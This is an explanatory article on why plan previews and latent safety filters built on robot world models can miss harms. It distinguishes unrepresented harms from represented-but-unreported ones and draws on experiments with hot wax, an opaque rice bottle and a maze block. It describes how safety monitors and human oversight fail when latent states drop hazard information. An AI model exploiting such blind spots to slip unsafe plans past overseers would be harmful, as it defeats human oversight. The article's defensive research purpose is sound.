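# Harms missing from world-model plan previews: unrepresented versus represented but unreported

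## How a plan preview is made, and two ways it can miss a harm

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a proposed sequence of actions. Engineers build world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs so that the machine can compare several plans before carrying one out. People use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators, video generators, and models that output both actions and predictions among its meanings.

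Some of these systems also show the prediction to a person as a plan preview, which may be a video, a trajectory, a line of text or a score. The person uses it to decide whether to approve the plan or stop it. This works as a safety measure only if harmful plans look different from harmless ones in the preview, and sometimes they don't. The world model may lack the information needed to predict the harm, or it may have that information but lose it in the last step, when the preview is rendered. The viewer cannot tell which of these happened, and fixing one usually doesn't help with the other.

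### From the camera to the screen

A kitchen robot might propose to move a pan from the hob to the counter and set it against a folded tea towel. This is harmless if the pan is cold, but the towel burns if the pan is still hot.

The chain starts with a sensor reading, here a colour image from a camera. A colour image does not record temperature directly, and Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found that colour was a poor proxy for it in an experiment with a real robot tending a pan of wax. The image may still contain indirect signs of heat. Suppose this hob has a small red lamp that stays lit while the ring is hot.

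An encoder then turns the image into a latent state, the list of numbers in which the world model summarises the situation. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale example, a family of robot world models from Meta. The encoder divides each camera image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers. A predictor then computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. RoboJEPA's predictor has up to 8 billion parameters and also takes in readings of the robot's own position. The model feeds each predicted state back into the predictor with the next action in the plan, until it has a latent state for the moment when the pan touches the towel.

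RoboJEPA can plan without generating images. Its planner encodes an image of the goal once, then searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's latent. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) counted 45,000 predicted transitions for a single plan in a standard search of this sort, all from latent to latent. Viewing the predictions requires a decoder, which turns a latent state into something a human can inspect. For an earlier robot model, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a decoder separately, on single frames, with a loss that penalises squared pixel error. It then applied the decoder unchanged to the predictor's output, which the decoder had not been trained on.

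The video is a by-product of planning. The robot ranks its plans by a set of numbers, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the winning plan's numbers into a video for a person to judge. The decoder might leave out a hazard such as smoke. A curl of smoke covers few pixels, so omitting it adds little to a pixel loss, and recordings of ordinary robot work contain few burning towels to learn from. Neither point proves that a decoder will drop a given hazard, but this kind of training does little to make it keep one.

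The two kinds of missing harm differ in whether the predicted latent state contains the information needed to predict the harm. If it doesn't, no function of that state could predict the harm, and the harm is unrepresented. A harm is represented but unreported when some function could read it from the predicted latent state but the preview omits it.

A preview can miss the harm from the hot pan in either way. The harm is unrepresented if the final latent state is the same for a hot pan against a towel as for a cold one. This could happen because the lamp has burned out, so hot and cold pans produce the same camera image. The lamp may also be lit but appear only as a dot in the corner, and the encoder may produce the same numbers with or without it. Or the encoder may represent the lamp, but the predictor may lose the information about where the pan came from once it has left the hob. The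 harm is represented but unreported if the final latent state differs between the hot and cold pans, but the decoder draws the same clean towel for both.

When the predictor loses a fact, the fact remains in the present latent state, and someone could build an alarm that uses that state. The fact still counts as unrepresented because the preview is made from the predicted latent state, which no longer contains it.

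Missing information is also harder to notice in a learned latent state than in one that engineers specified by hand. An engineer would include pan temperature even if the robot had no thermometer, and the software could at least track a wide range of possible values. Kim and colleagues call this a known unknown. A latent state learned from colour images may not represent temperature at all. Temperature is then what they call an unknown unknown, and the model cannot give an uncertainty estimate for it.

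### What different world models leave out

How much information is lost before reaching the decoder depends heavily on what the developers trained the model to predict. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world models along a spectrum, from those that try to reproduce every pixel to those that keep only what is relevant to the value of an action.

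Models that generate future images or video are near the pixel end. One example is Genie, which learns controllable environments from unlabelled footage. Their output doubles as a preview, but *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that realism can conceal wrong physics. Properties that can't be seen directly, such as the heat of a pan or the weight of a closed bottle, appear in a video only through their visible effects.

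Other models predict compact latents and may never reconstruct the scene. Developers train the latent to support prediction or control and let it discard other details, which can include signs of a hazard. No one will notice that these details are missing by reading the latent's values.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes the three networks in MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. One encodes the observation into a hidden state, another steps that state forward under an action and predicts the reward, and the last outputs a recommended policy and a value. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's systems, notes that the hidden state need not hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. Training shapes it only for quantities that matter to planning. The natural preview from such a model is a score. If designers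 built the kitchen robot this way and rewarded it for a clear hob but forgot to penalise fire, nothing in training would push the hidden state to keep the red lamp.

For planning, it seems reasonable for a latent state to leave out information the agent doesn't need. Zhu calls a latent control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can perform as well as one with the full history of observations, and Kim's paper on latent state design argues that a latent is better when it fits its role, whether or not it preserves more. But Zhu's standard measures performance by the reward the developers wrote down, and Wang and colleagues point out that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. Showing a person what might go wrong is a separate role for the latent state, and often nobody has trained it for that.

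Some driving systems, such as OccWorld, predict objects or occupancy instead. Occupancy means which parts of the surrounding space will contain something, and when. A preview can then be a map with boxes on it, which a person can quickly check for collisions. Wang and colleagues list rare objects and hidden ones among the likely omissions. In a kitchen, an occupancy preview would also omit heat, because a hot pan fills the same space as a cold one.

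Real systems mix these designs, and some use one network both to choose an action and to predict its outcome. In those systems, a single missing fact can make both the plan and the check on it wrong.

### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory offers a way to say how much has gone missing, and where. Let Y be the harm label, equal to 1 if the plan ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of it, and a foregone conclusion has none. The mutual information between Y and some signal X is the amount by which the signal reduces that uncertainty, on average:

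I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left about the harm once the signal is known. The mutual information is zero if the signal is useless for predicting the harm, and equals H(Y) if the signal removes all uncertainty about it. Kim and colleagues apply this measure to sensor readings and safety labels, and divide by H(Y) so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

Now write X for the sensor reading, Z for the latent state, Z′ for the predicted latent state and V for the preview. For a fixed plan,

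H(Y) ≥ I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z) ≥ I(Y; Z′) ≥ I(Y; V)

No later stage can hold more information about the harm than an earlier one. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes (Tulsiani, 2025), proves in a few lines. In the last link, the decoder computes V from Z′ alone, so V adds no information about Y once Z′ is known, and H(Y | Z′) = H(Y | Z′, V). Removing Z′ cannot reduce the uncertainty about Y, so H(Y | Z′, V) ≤ H(Y | V). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) shows that V holds no more information about Y than Z′ does. The same argument applies to the earlier links.

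The predictor adds general knowledge of physics from its training. If it has learned that hot pans burn towels, it can turn "hot pan" into "burning towel". But the information that this particular pan is hot has to come from the latent state. If the latent state is the same whether the pan is hot or cold, the predictor's output can't depend on which is true. Random sampling inside the predictor doesn't help either, as long as the random draws have nothing to do with the pan. A side channel would help. If the decoder also receives the original camera frame, V no longer depends on Z′ alone, and the analysis must count the frame as part of the latent.

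The condition "for a fixed plan" matters because the inequality can appear to fail when plans vary. Tulsiani gives an example with two independent fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they differ. The same structure applies to a hob if one coin flip decides which of two rings is hot and the other decides which ring the robot will set a plastic tray on. Learning that the left ring is hot then gives 0 bits about whether the tray will melt, but it gives one bit to someone who also knows where the tray is going. The predictor receives both the latent state and the plan, so if plans vary, its output could hold more information about the harm than the latent state did. With the plan fixed, this cannot happen.

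The viewer's total loss, the uncertainty about the harm that remains after the preview, now splits into four parts:

H(Y) − I(Y; V) = [H(Y) − I(Y; X)] + [I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)] + [I(Y; Z) − I(Y; Z′)] + [I(Y; Z′) − I(Y; V)]

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the sum is exact, and no bracket is negative, by the data-processing inequality. The brackets are, in order, the losses at the sensor, the encoder, the predictor and the display. Loss at any of the first three makes a harm unrepresented, and loss at the display makes it unreported.

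Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that if two physical states give the same latent, any function of that latent and the proposed action gives the same result for both. They also show that two states with the same observation must share a latent. A second encoder can therefore recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the sensor failed to record.

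It also matters which term a given kind of progress shrinks. Zholus and colleagues show that RoboJEPA's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows, and that robots plan better as it falls. They keep the encoder fixed throughout and measure the error in the encoder's own features, so the improvement is in the predictor term. A fact that the encoder dropped does not appear in the prediction target, so the model is not penalized for lacking it, whatever its size.

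### One hundred plans

Suppose the kitchen robot proposes the same movement on 100 occasions, and count each occasion as a plan. On 10 of them the pan is hot and the towel burns. Before the preview, the uncertainty about each plan is

H(Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

Model A gives all 100 plans the same predicted latent state. Model B gives one predicted latent state to the 10 harmful plans and a different one to the 90 harmless plans. Both decoders produce the same reassuring video for every plan, in which the pan moves to the counter and sits beside an intact towel. The viewer therefore learns nothing from either model about whether a plan is harmful. After the video, the chance of a fire is still 10 in 100, unless the viewer knows something else, such as that they just cooked on that hob.

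A readout is any function that reports something from a latent state. On model B, a simple classifier can turn on a red light for the 10 harmful plans, and the viewer recovers the full 0.47 bits without any change to the world model. The light is less lifelike than a video, but for predicting this harm it is what Tulsiani calls a sufficient statistic, a processed signal that keeps all the relevant information. On model A, the classifier receives the same input for all 100 plans, so it gives the same answer for all of them. It can either allow every plan, including the 10 that burn a towel, or stop every plan, including the 90 harmless ones. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action against predicted harm and substitutes a safe action when needed, has the same limitation if it works from that latent state.

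Most real models probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine a model C whose predicted latent state puts 20 plans in one group and 80 in another, with all 10 harmful plans in the group of 20. A plan in that group is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for a fifth of the plans, or 0.20 bits per plan on average. The latent state contains the other 0.27 bits, but rendering loses them if model C produces the same video as the other models.

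| Model | Bits lost by the end of the predictor | Bits lost at the display | Bits that reach the viewer | Best use of a readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | Pass all 100 plans or stop all 100 |
| B | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | Stop exactly the 10 harmful plans |
| C | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 | Stop 20 plans, of which 10 are harmful |

Model C has both blind spots. Wang and colleagues propose assigning each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong and treating what happens downstream as propagation. This is a sensible way to find a root cause, but applying it carelessly to model C would attribute the failure to an early stage and overlook the display, which independently lost more than half of the available warning. The sum in bits includes both losses.

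Training might let a model discard information about a hazard if the hazard is rare. If only 1 plan in 1,000 in the example were harmful, the uncertainty about harm would drop to about 0.011 bits per plan. A model that kept no information about the harm would then lose very little information on average, however bad the fire.

Model B also won't necessarily do better than model A on prediction error, the usual test of a world model, and could do worse. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input. Its next latent state is perfectly predictable but carries no information. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) finds the same danger in safety checks that run on a lossy latent. Even if the predictor reproduces the latent's motion exactly, leaving no model error to detect, the check can report that an unsafe physical situation is safe.

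The preview can't distinguish the models either, because A and B produce the same 100 videos. Nor can the fires, which show only that the preview missed ten of them in both kitchens. Someone has to examine the latent states. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on latent states to test whether it can read a given fact from them. They can also compare a minimal pair, two scenes or plans that are identical except for the feature that makes one of them harmful. Mootz and colleagues show two scenes that differ only in the position of a block, so that the same push is a hazard in one and safe in the other. In the kitchen, the pair would be the same pan, hot and cold. If the two predicted latent states are identical, no readout of them can separate that pair. If they differ, a readout might separate them, although it is harder than it looks to determine what a probe's success or failure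 proves.

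## A cooking robot that cannot see heat or the contents of a bottle

Kim and colleagues tested a case similar to the hot pan on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3. In one cooking task the arm had to keep a pan of wax from overheating, and in another it had to avoid spilling rice from an opaque bottle. A colour camera does not record the source of the danger in either task. For each task, they trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour images plus data from a second sensor, a thermal camera for the wax and a touch sensor for the rice.

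No person watched a preview in these trials. An automatic filter read the world model's predictions and decided whether the robot could go on.

### How a latent safety filter works

The filter for the wax follows a method from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They designed it for failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

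The method starts from recordings in which people have marked each moment as safe or failed. A classifier learns from these to compute a score ℓ(z) from the latent state z, positive for safe and negative for failed. A second function, the value V(z), extends the score into the future. It is the lowest score that the robot would reach from z if it did its best to stay safe:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

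Here z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. A state is no safer than its present score, and no safer than the best state the robot can reach next. If V is negative, the world model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. Training also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V. When the robot proposes an action, the filter computes V for the predicted result and allows the action if V is above a small threshold; otherwise, the robot uses the fallback policy.

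Kim and colleagues trained their robot's fallback on the world model's own predictions rather than in the real world. These predictions started from five recorded time steps and ran up to 16 steps forward. Missing information can therefore cause the filter to step in at the wrong moment or the fallback to learn the wrong escape.

### Wax on a hot plate

For the wax, the researchers steered the arm by hand through 180 recorded trajectories, some safe and some not, and held back 40 for evaluation. They labeled safety from the thermal images, using a limit of 72°C. In the trials, the robot's ordinary program gripped a pan full of wax and held it over the hot plate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan.

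With thermal images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it lifted the pan in 3 of 20. Even with so few trials, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the colour-only lift rate is 4% to 39%. A trial also ended when the model's own failure score turned negative, so a missed lift doesn't always mean that overheating was measured. However, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's project page, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), reports that the wax overheated under the colour-only filter.

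The colour-only model mistook cool wax for hot wax more often than the reverse. After five time steps of history, it labelled almost no unsafe samples as safe, but 13% of all samples were false alarms, meaning safe samples that it labelled unsafe. When it predicted 16 steps ahead, false alarms rose to 15%, against 0.4% for the model with thermal images. Both models labelled about 2% of all samples safe when they were unsafe, which is roughly a fifth of the unsafe samples.

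These false alarms did so much damage because some of them were about lifting the pan. Kim and colleagues compared each model's prediction with a recording of the arm lifting the pan. Both models correctly predicted that the pan would rise. The colour-only model also predicted a failure, although lifting was safe. The project page describes this model's output as "visually correct but unsafe predictions". A fallback trained on such predictions learns to avoid lifting, the one movement that would save the wax.

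In a simulation that isolates the problem, a vehicle drives around a plane with a hot disc in the middle, warming up inside the disc and cooling down outside it. The colour images are drawn to show a burn only once the vehicle has left the disc. The colour-only policy learned to stop and stay inside the disc, where the vehicle kept overheating but no burn ever appeared in the image. The policy with thermal images accelerated out of the disc before the vehicle overheated.

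Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the current observation doesn't reveal a quantity that safety depends on. In the sum of losses from the previous section, most of the warning is lost at the sensor, and the harm is unrepresented.

### Why 87% accuracy can mean very little

The researchers' diagnostic test is meant to find such a gap before a robot ruins any wax. They train a probe to predict the safety label from the encoder's description of an image, then score the probe in several ways. For the wax, the probe reached 87% accuracy with colour images but scored only 0.22 on normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the image removes.

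Accuracy looks good here because few samples were unsafe. About 90% of the wax samples in the latent-state evaluation were safe, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would be right about 90% of the time on similar data while providing no information about which samples were unsafe. At that rate, the uncertainty about whether a sample is safe is 0.47 bits, the same as for the 100 plans in the earlier example. A score of 0.22 means that the colour image removes about 0.10 bits of that uncertainty.

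The F1 score, which combines two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, can mislead in the same way. With "safe" as the class to detect, the colour-only latent state scored 0.92 for the wax, but answering "safe" every time would have scored about 0.95 on the same samples.

Mutual information is hard to compute directly for images, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from the probe's stated probabilities:

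I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P, Q)

H(P, Q) is the cross-entropy, the average of the penalty −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the probe gave to the true label. A probe that outputs "90% safe" for every sample has an average penalty of exactly H(Y) and scores zero. To score higher, it has to raise its probability of danger for the samples that are dangerous.

An engineer who checked only accuracy might accept the gap between colour images (86%) and thermal images (98%) in the simulated vehicle task. The gap was much wider on normalised mutual information, where colour images scored 0.18 and thermal images 0.91.

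The score is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe can miss a pattern that a stronger one would find. The probe also works on the encoder's output, so it can't distinguish heat that the camera never recorded from a visible cue that the encoder dropped. For the wax, there is a separate reason to attribute the low score to the camera, since colour images don't measure temperature. They do show wax melting, which presumably accounts for much of the 0.22.

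The model might also have more information than a single image contains. The world model for the wax, a version of a design called Dreamer, is recurrent, so its latent state carries information forward from earlier images and could in principle track how long the pan has been on the plate. But in the researchers' test the model had five time steps at three per second, less than two seconds of history, and most of the gap between colour and thermal images remained.

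### Training with a thermal camera and running without one

Fitting every robot with a thermal camera may be too expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore tried a third model, which receives only colour images but is trained to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. This is privileged supervision, meaning training with extra sensors or labels that the system will not have in use. Reconstructing the thermal image forces the model to keep any clues to temperature in the colour images in its latent state.

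| World model for the wax | Images it receives | Images it learns to reconstruct | False alarms about the present state, share of all samples | Lifts in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour | Colour | 13.1% | 3 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 0.1% | 20 |
| Colour, with thermal supervision | Colour | Colour and thermal | 7.7% | 20 |

Thermal supervision raised the lift rate from 15% to 100%. But the thermally supervised model's encoder had an information score of 0.15, about as low as the ordinary colour model's, because training cannot add heat information to a colour image.

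Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model having learned how actions change the temperature. To choose to lift the pan, the robot only has to judge that the wax will be safer off the plate than on it. That is true at both 50°C and 71°C, so the robot can act without knowing which temperature is the actual one. The plain colour model got even this relative judgement wrong.

The third model remained weak at timing the lift, which requires an absolute judgement. The researchers recorded how bright the wax was in the thermal image when each filter intervened, on a scale where 0.75 marked the limit. The filter with a thermal camera consistently intervened just below the limit. The two without one intervened over a much wider range, and generally earlier, so a cook who wanted wax at 70°C might often get it back too cool. These early lifts result from the lack of a temperature reading,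 but a safety filter should probably err in that direction.

The second model in the table both received thermal images and learned to reconstruct them, so these trials don't show which of the two mattered. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in properties such as stiffness. They measured how well a linear probe could predict stiffness from the latent state, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

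A model that received touch readings but wasn't trained to predict them scored −0.01. One that received only images but was trained to predict touch scored 0.43, and one that both received touch readings and was trained to predict them scored 0.50. Stiffness slightly affects how the objects move, and training the model to predict touch apparently made it retain that information. If heat behaves like stiffness, adding a thermal camera to a robot could help very little unless something in the training also depends on the camera's readings.

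*PIGDreamer* (2025) also uses privileged supervision for safety. It trains a world model and its surrounding components with the simulator's underlying state, which the finished agent cannot observe. It reports better results than earlier safe-learning methods across several benchmarks.

### A bottle that may or may not contain rice

For the second job, the researchers recorded 650 trajectories of an arm handling an opaque bottle. Tilting the bottle is harmless if it is empty but can spill rice if there is any inside. The two cases look the same to a colour camera until the rice starts to fall.

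Unlike the wax, a spill is easy to see once it happens. Someone working from colour video alone would label the recordings correctly, but too late for the robot to use the labels. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, meaning that the failure is observable when it occurs but the available observations don't allow a reliable forecast. Such a gap can occur even when the predictor works properly. Here, the camera never recorded what was in the bottle, so the information was again lost at the sensor.

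The control loop was simpler than the one for the wax. A learned policy proposed a chunk of 16 actions, about one second of movement. The world model predicted eight frames for that chunk, and a classifier gave each frame a probability of a spill. If the highest of the eight probabilities was below a threshold, the filter let the robot carry out the first half of the chunk and plan again. Otherwise the robot held still.

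The colour-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action chunks that ended in a spill. A person who saw "under 20%" beside a plan might well approve it.

Even a well-trained model can output a low spill probability just before a spill. If it can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones, the best it can do is estimate how often the movement causes a spill across all the bottles that look alike. If that happens one time in ten, a perfectly calibrated model would output 0.1 for both full and empty bottles, including before every spill.

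The wax model tended to raise false alarms and the rice model tended to miss harms, although both lacked the information needed to tell safe from unsafe. How the two classifiers were trained probably explains much of this difference. For the wax, the researchers averaged the error separately over safe and unsafe samples, which gives the rare unsafe samples as much total weight as the common safe ones and pushes ambiguous cases towards "unsafe". For the rice, they used a standard loss without that correction, which favours the more common class. Designers can influence which kind of error a model makes even when missing information makes errors unavoidable.

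Touch reveals whether the bottle contains rice, because rice makes the bottle heavier and changes how it presses on the gripper. The second rice model received readings from a GelSight sensor, which records how an object deforms a soft pad. During a forecast, the researchers held the touch reading at its last measured value so that the model couldn't use future readings. The amount of rice in the bottle doesn't change before it tips, so that one reading can be used for the whole forecast.

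Touch can also improve the predicted video itself. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) found that models without touch data tended to make objects vanish or jump from place to place. Adding fingertip sensors cut the normalised distance between predicted and true object motion by a third.

### Setting the alarm threshold from recorded spills

A threshold of 0.2 is far too high if over half of all spills score below it. Kim and colleagues chose their alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out harmful examples to keep the miss rate below a chosen level. They accepted a miss rate of 12% and used 50 calibration trajectories.

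A developer can set the threshold using recorded spills held out of training. For each spill, the developer runs the world model on the action chunk that caused it and notes the highest spill probability in the forecast. Sorting these probabilities shows how low the threshold must be for only a few of the recorded spills to fall below it.

With 50 spills and a 12% miss rate, the threshold is the sixth-lowest number. If a 51st spill comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest six places, and the chance of that is 6/51, or 11.8%, however good or bad the model is.

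Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even when the score is bad, but the result is then not useful. Similarly, Mootz and colleagues point out that a safety filter's bound on missed hazards holds for any latent state, but the number of safe actions it refuses depends on which latent state it uses.

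In the rice trials, calibration produced a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter therefore had to stop any plan with a predicted spill chance of 2% or more, and many harmless plans exceed that. The robot went on to pour an empty bottle in only 18% of trials with colour alone, compared with 60% with touch.

The 18% is close to the rate expected if the spill probabilities were unrelated to the bottle's contents. In that case, a threshold that let through 12% of spills would also let through about 12% of harmless pours. The comparison is rough, because one trial involves several decisions and the guarantee covers one at a time, but it suggests that the colour-only filter achieved most of its safety by refusing to pour. Even with touch, the robot refused 40% of the empty bottles.

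The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration spills and new ones, so an unlucky calibration set of 50 can give a higher miss rate. It also assumes that future spills resemble the recorded ones, so it no longer holds if a team calibrates with rice and then fills the bottle with oil.

Two later filters try to handle unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several predictors of the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. They calibrate the disagreement threshold on whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other.

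Cao and Bansal (2026) found in *When World Models Lie* that such disagreement can stay low even when the predictions are wrong. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next observation, and becomes more conservative as the error grows. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that raised its speed by half. Their filter steered the car away in time, but the earlier filters did not prevent a crash.

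Neither idea would help much with the wax. A pan at 73°C can look entirely familiar, so nothing would make the predictors disagree, and if the latent states leave out temperature, there may be no prediction error to detect.

### What a person would have seen

Replacing the filter with a person would not have restored the missing information, because the preview a person sees is generated from the same predicted latent state that the filter used directly.

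A viewer may know from another source that the bottle is full, but someone supervising the robot remotely probably won't. A person can also do worse than the filter, which applied a threshold of 0.02 without exception. A human operator is unlikely to reject plan after plan over a 2% risk.

A small change to the wax experiment would turn an unrepresented harm into one that is represented but unreported, though nobody has run this version. The model that receives both colour and thermal images separates safe from overheated wax almost perfectly in its latent state, with errors of about 0.1% in each direction. It can also produce two pictures of the predicted future, one in colour and one thermal. The change would be to show viewers only the colour picture, which designers might do because it is easier to understand.

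Suppose two plans each hold the pan over the plate for another five seconds, one starting at 50°C and the other at 71°C. If the wax looks the same in both, the viewer sees two nearly identical videos of a pan that doesn't move. The predicted latent states differ, and a classifier could detect from them that the second plan ends in overheating, so the harm is now represented but unreported. The designers could fix this in an afternoon by showing the thermal picture too or adding a warning light driven by the classifier.

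The display of the model with thermal supervision needs the most care. This model can also produce a thermal picture of the future, but only from colour input. Research on translating colour images into thermal ones shows how unreliable such a picture can be. *Text2Thermal* (2026) describes two cars that look identical in colour but completely different in a thermal image, because someone has just driven one of them. Many thermal images fit the same colour image, so a system that outputs only one must pick one or blend them. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a translator can only reproduce heat patterns learned from its training data.

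A world model has an advantage over these translators because it also uses recent history and the robot's actions. But its thermal image is still an estimate, even though it looks like a measurement. *ThermalGen* (2025), which generates realistic thermal images from colour ones, warns that people in safety-critical settings could mistake its output for real thermal data. In the wax task, a viewer who mistook the predicted image for a thermometer reading might wait until the wax seemed to approach 72°C. The filter built on the same model lifted the pan early, so it never had to rely on that estimate.

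## A maze obstacle that the encoder discards

The cooking robot's sensor did not record the warning. Mootz and colleagues studied a simulated robot whose camera recorded the hazard but whose encoder left it out of the latent state.

In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. The maze has seven free cells, and in each episode a block fills one at random. The encoder takes two consecutive 64-by-64-pixel camera images, plus the ball's position and velocity, and turns them into a latent state of 192 numbers. The block appears in the images but not in the position and velocity readings.

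Each action is five consecutive pushes on the ball. A safety filter checks each proposed action, and the ball brakes if the filter rejects it. The researchers labelled an action a hazard if the pushes, or the braking afterwards, made the ball touch the block or a wall. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random pushing, in which about 17% of the actions were hazards.

### 600 pairs of scenes

To test whether a latent state represented the block, the researchers built pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action hit the block in one scene and missed it in the other. They found 1,794 combinations that met these conditions and randomly selected 600.

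The planner's latent state was nearly the same for both scenes in a pair. The median distance between them was about 0.00001 times the median distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. A filter built on this latent state made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. In 484 pairs it refused both, which stopped the ball needlessly in the safe scene. In the other 116 it accepted both, which let the ball hit the block in the hazardous scene.

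Half of the 1,200 scenes are hazardous, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a randomly drawn scene is hazardous. The filter's decision does not reduce this uncertainty.

The experiment did not include a preview, but a decoder would probably draw almost the same picture for both scenes, because it would receive almost the same numbers. If it were trained to minimise squared pixel error, it would do best by averaging over the places where the block might be, which would leave a faint smudge in each free cell. A person checking the plan would not see a solid block in the ball's path in either scene.

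### Why a better filter would not help

Write g for the sensors, which turn a physical state x into an observation, and E for the encoder. The latent state is then Φ(x) = E(g(x)). A filter r computes its decision from the latent state and the proposed action u. In this notation, the two results that Mootz and colleagues proved, introduced earlier, are:

- If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every action u.
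- If g(x) = g(x′), then Φ(x) = Φ(x′).

The first result implies that if the action is harmful in state x and safe in state x′, the filter must be wrong about one of them, however well it is built. The value function that protected the wax has the same limit, as does a monitor that detects errors in the world model's predictions, because both work from the latent state and the action.

The full and empty bottles gave the same colour image, so only another sensor could distinguish them. The two maze scenes give different images, but E discards the difference, so a second encoder that receives the same images could keep the block.

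The planner's latent states were not quite equal, so the proof doesn't rule out a classifier that magnifies a difference of one part in 100,000. The trained classifier didn't use this difference, and prediction errors would probably obscure it in a forecast.

Collecting evidence over time may not help either. *Latent Safety Filters* gives an example with a cart that moves along a track to balance a pole. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs start with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. Their latent states match at every moment, so even a monitor that remembered all of them could not tell the runs apart. Yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

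The same paper shows that discarded information can be less damaging when the hidden quantity settles down by itself, because the uncertainty then stays within a fixed range that a safety margin can cover. This doesn't apply to the block, which stays where it is and would first affect the ball's position and velocity when the ball hits it.

### Three places to use the safety labels

Someone who has recordings labelled safe or hazardous can use them in several ways, and Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs.

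The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent state. The second adds a label predictor to the world model during training, which pushes the encoder to keep information that helps predict the labels. The planner and the filter then share one latent state. The third also leaves the world model unchanged but trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels alone. The planner proposes actions using the world model's latent state, and the filter checks them using the smaller encoder's latent state.

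| Design | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen latent state | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Safety labels added to world-model training | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The researchers used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards, and on test data all three did. But the first filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Checking only the overall rate would not have revealed this problem, because the block causes only a small share of hazards. Most hazards involve walls, which never move, so a filter can anticipate them from the ball's position.

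The researchers also wanted to measure how many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse. Two recorded moments almost never share exactly the same latent state, so they grouped similar ones into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell j holds aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards,

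overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including any safe actions in that cell. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. It was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

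These numbers depend on cell size. With 200 clusters they fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, which is how the first filter refused only 30% of safe actions. The overlap is more useful for comparing latent states than for predicting how a real filter will behave.

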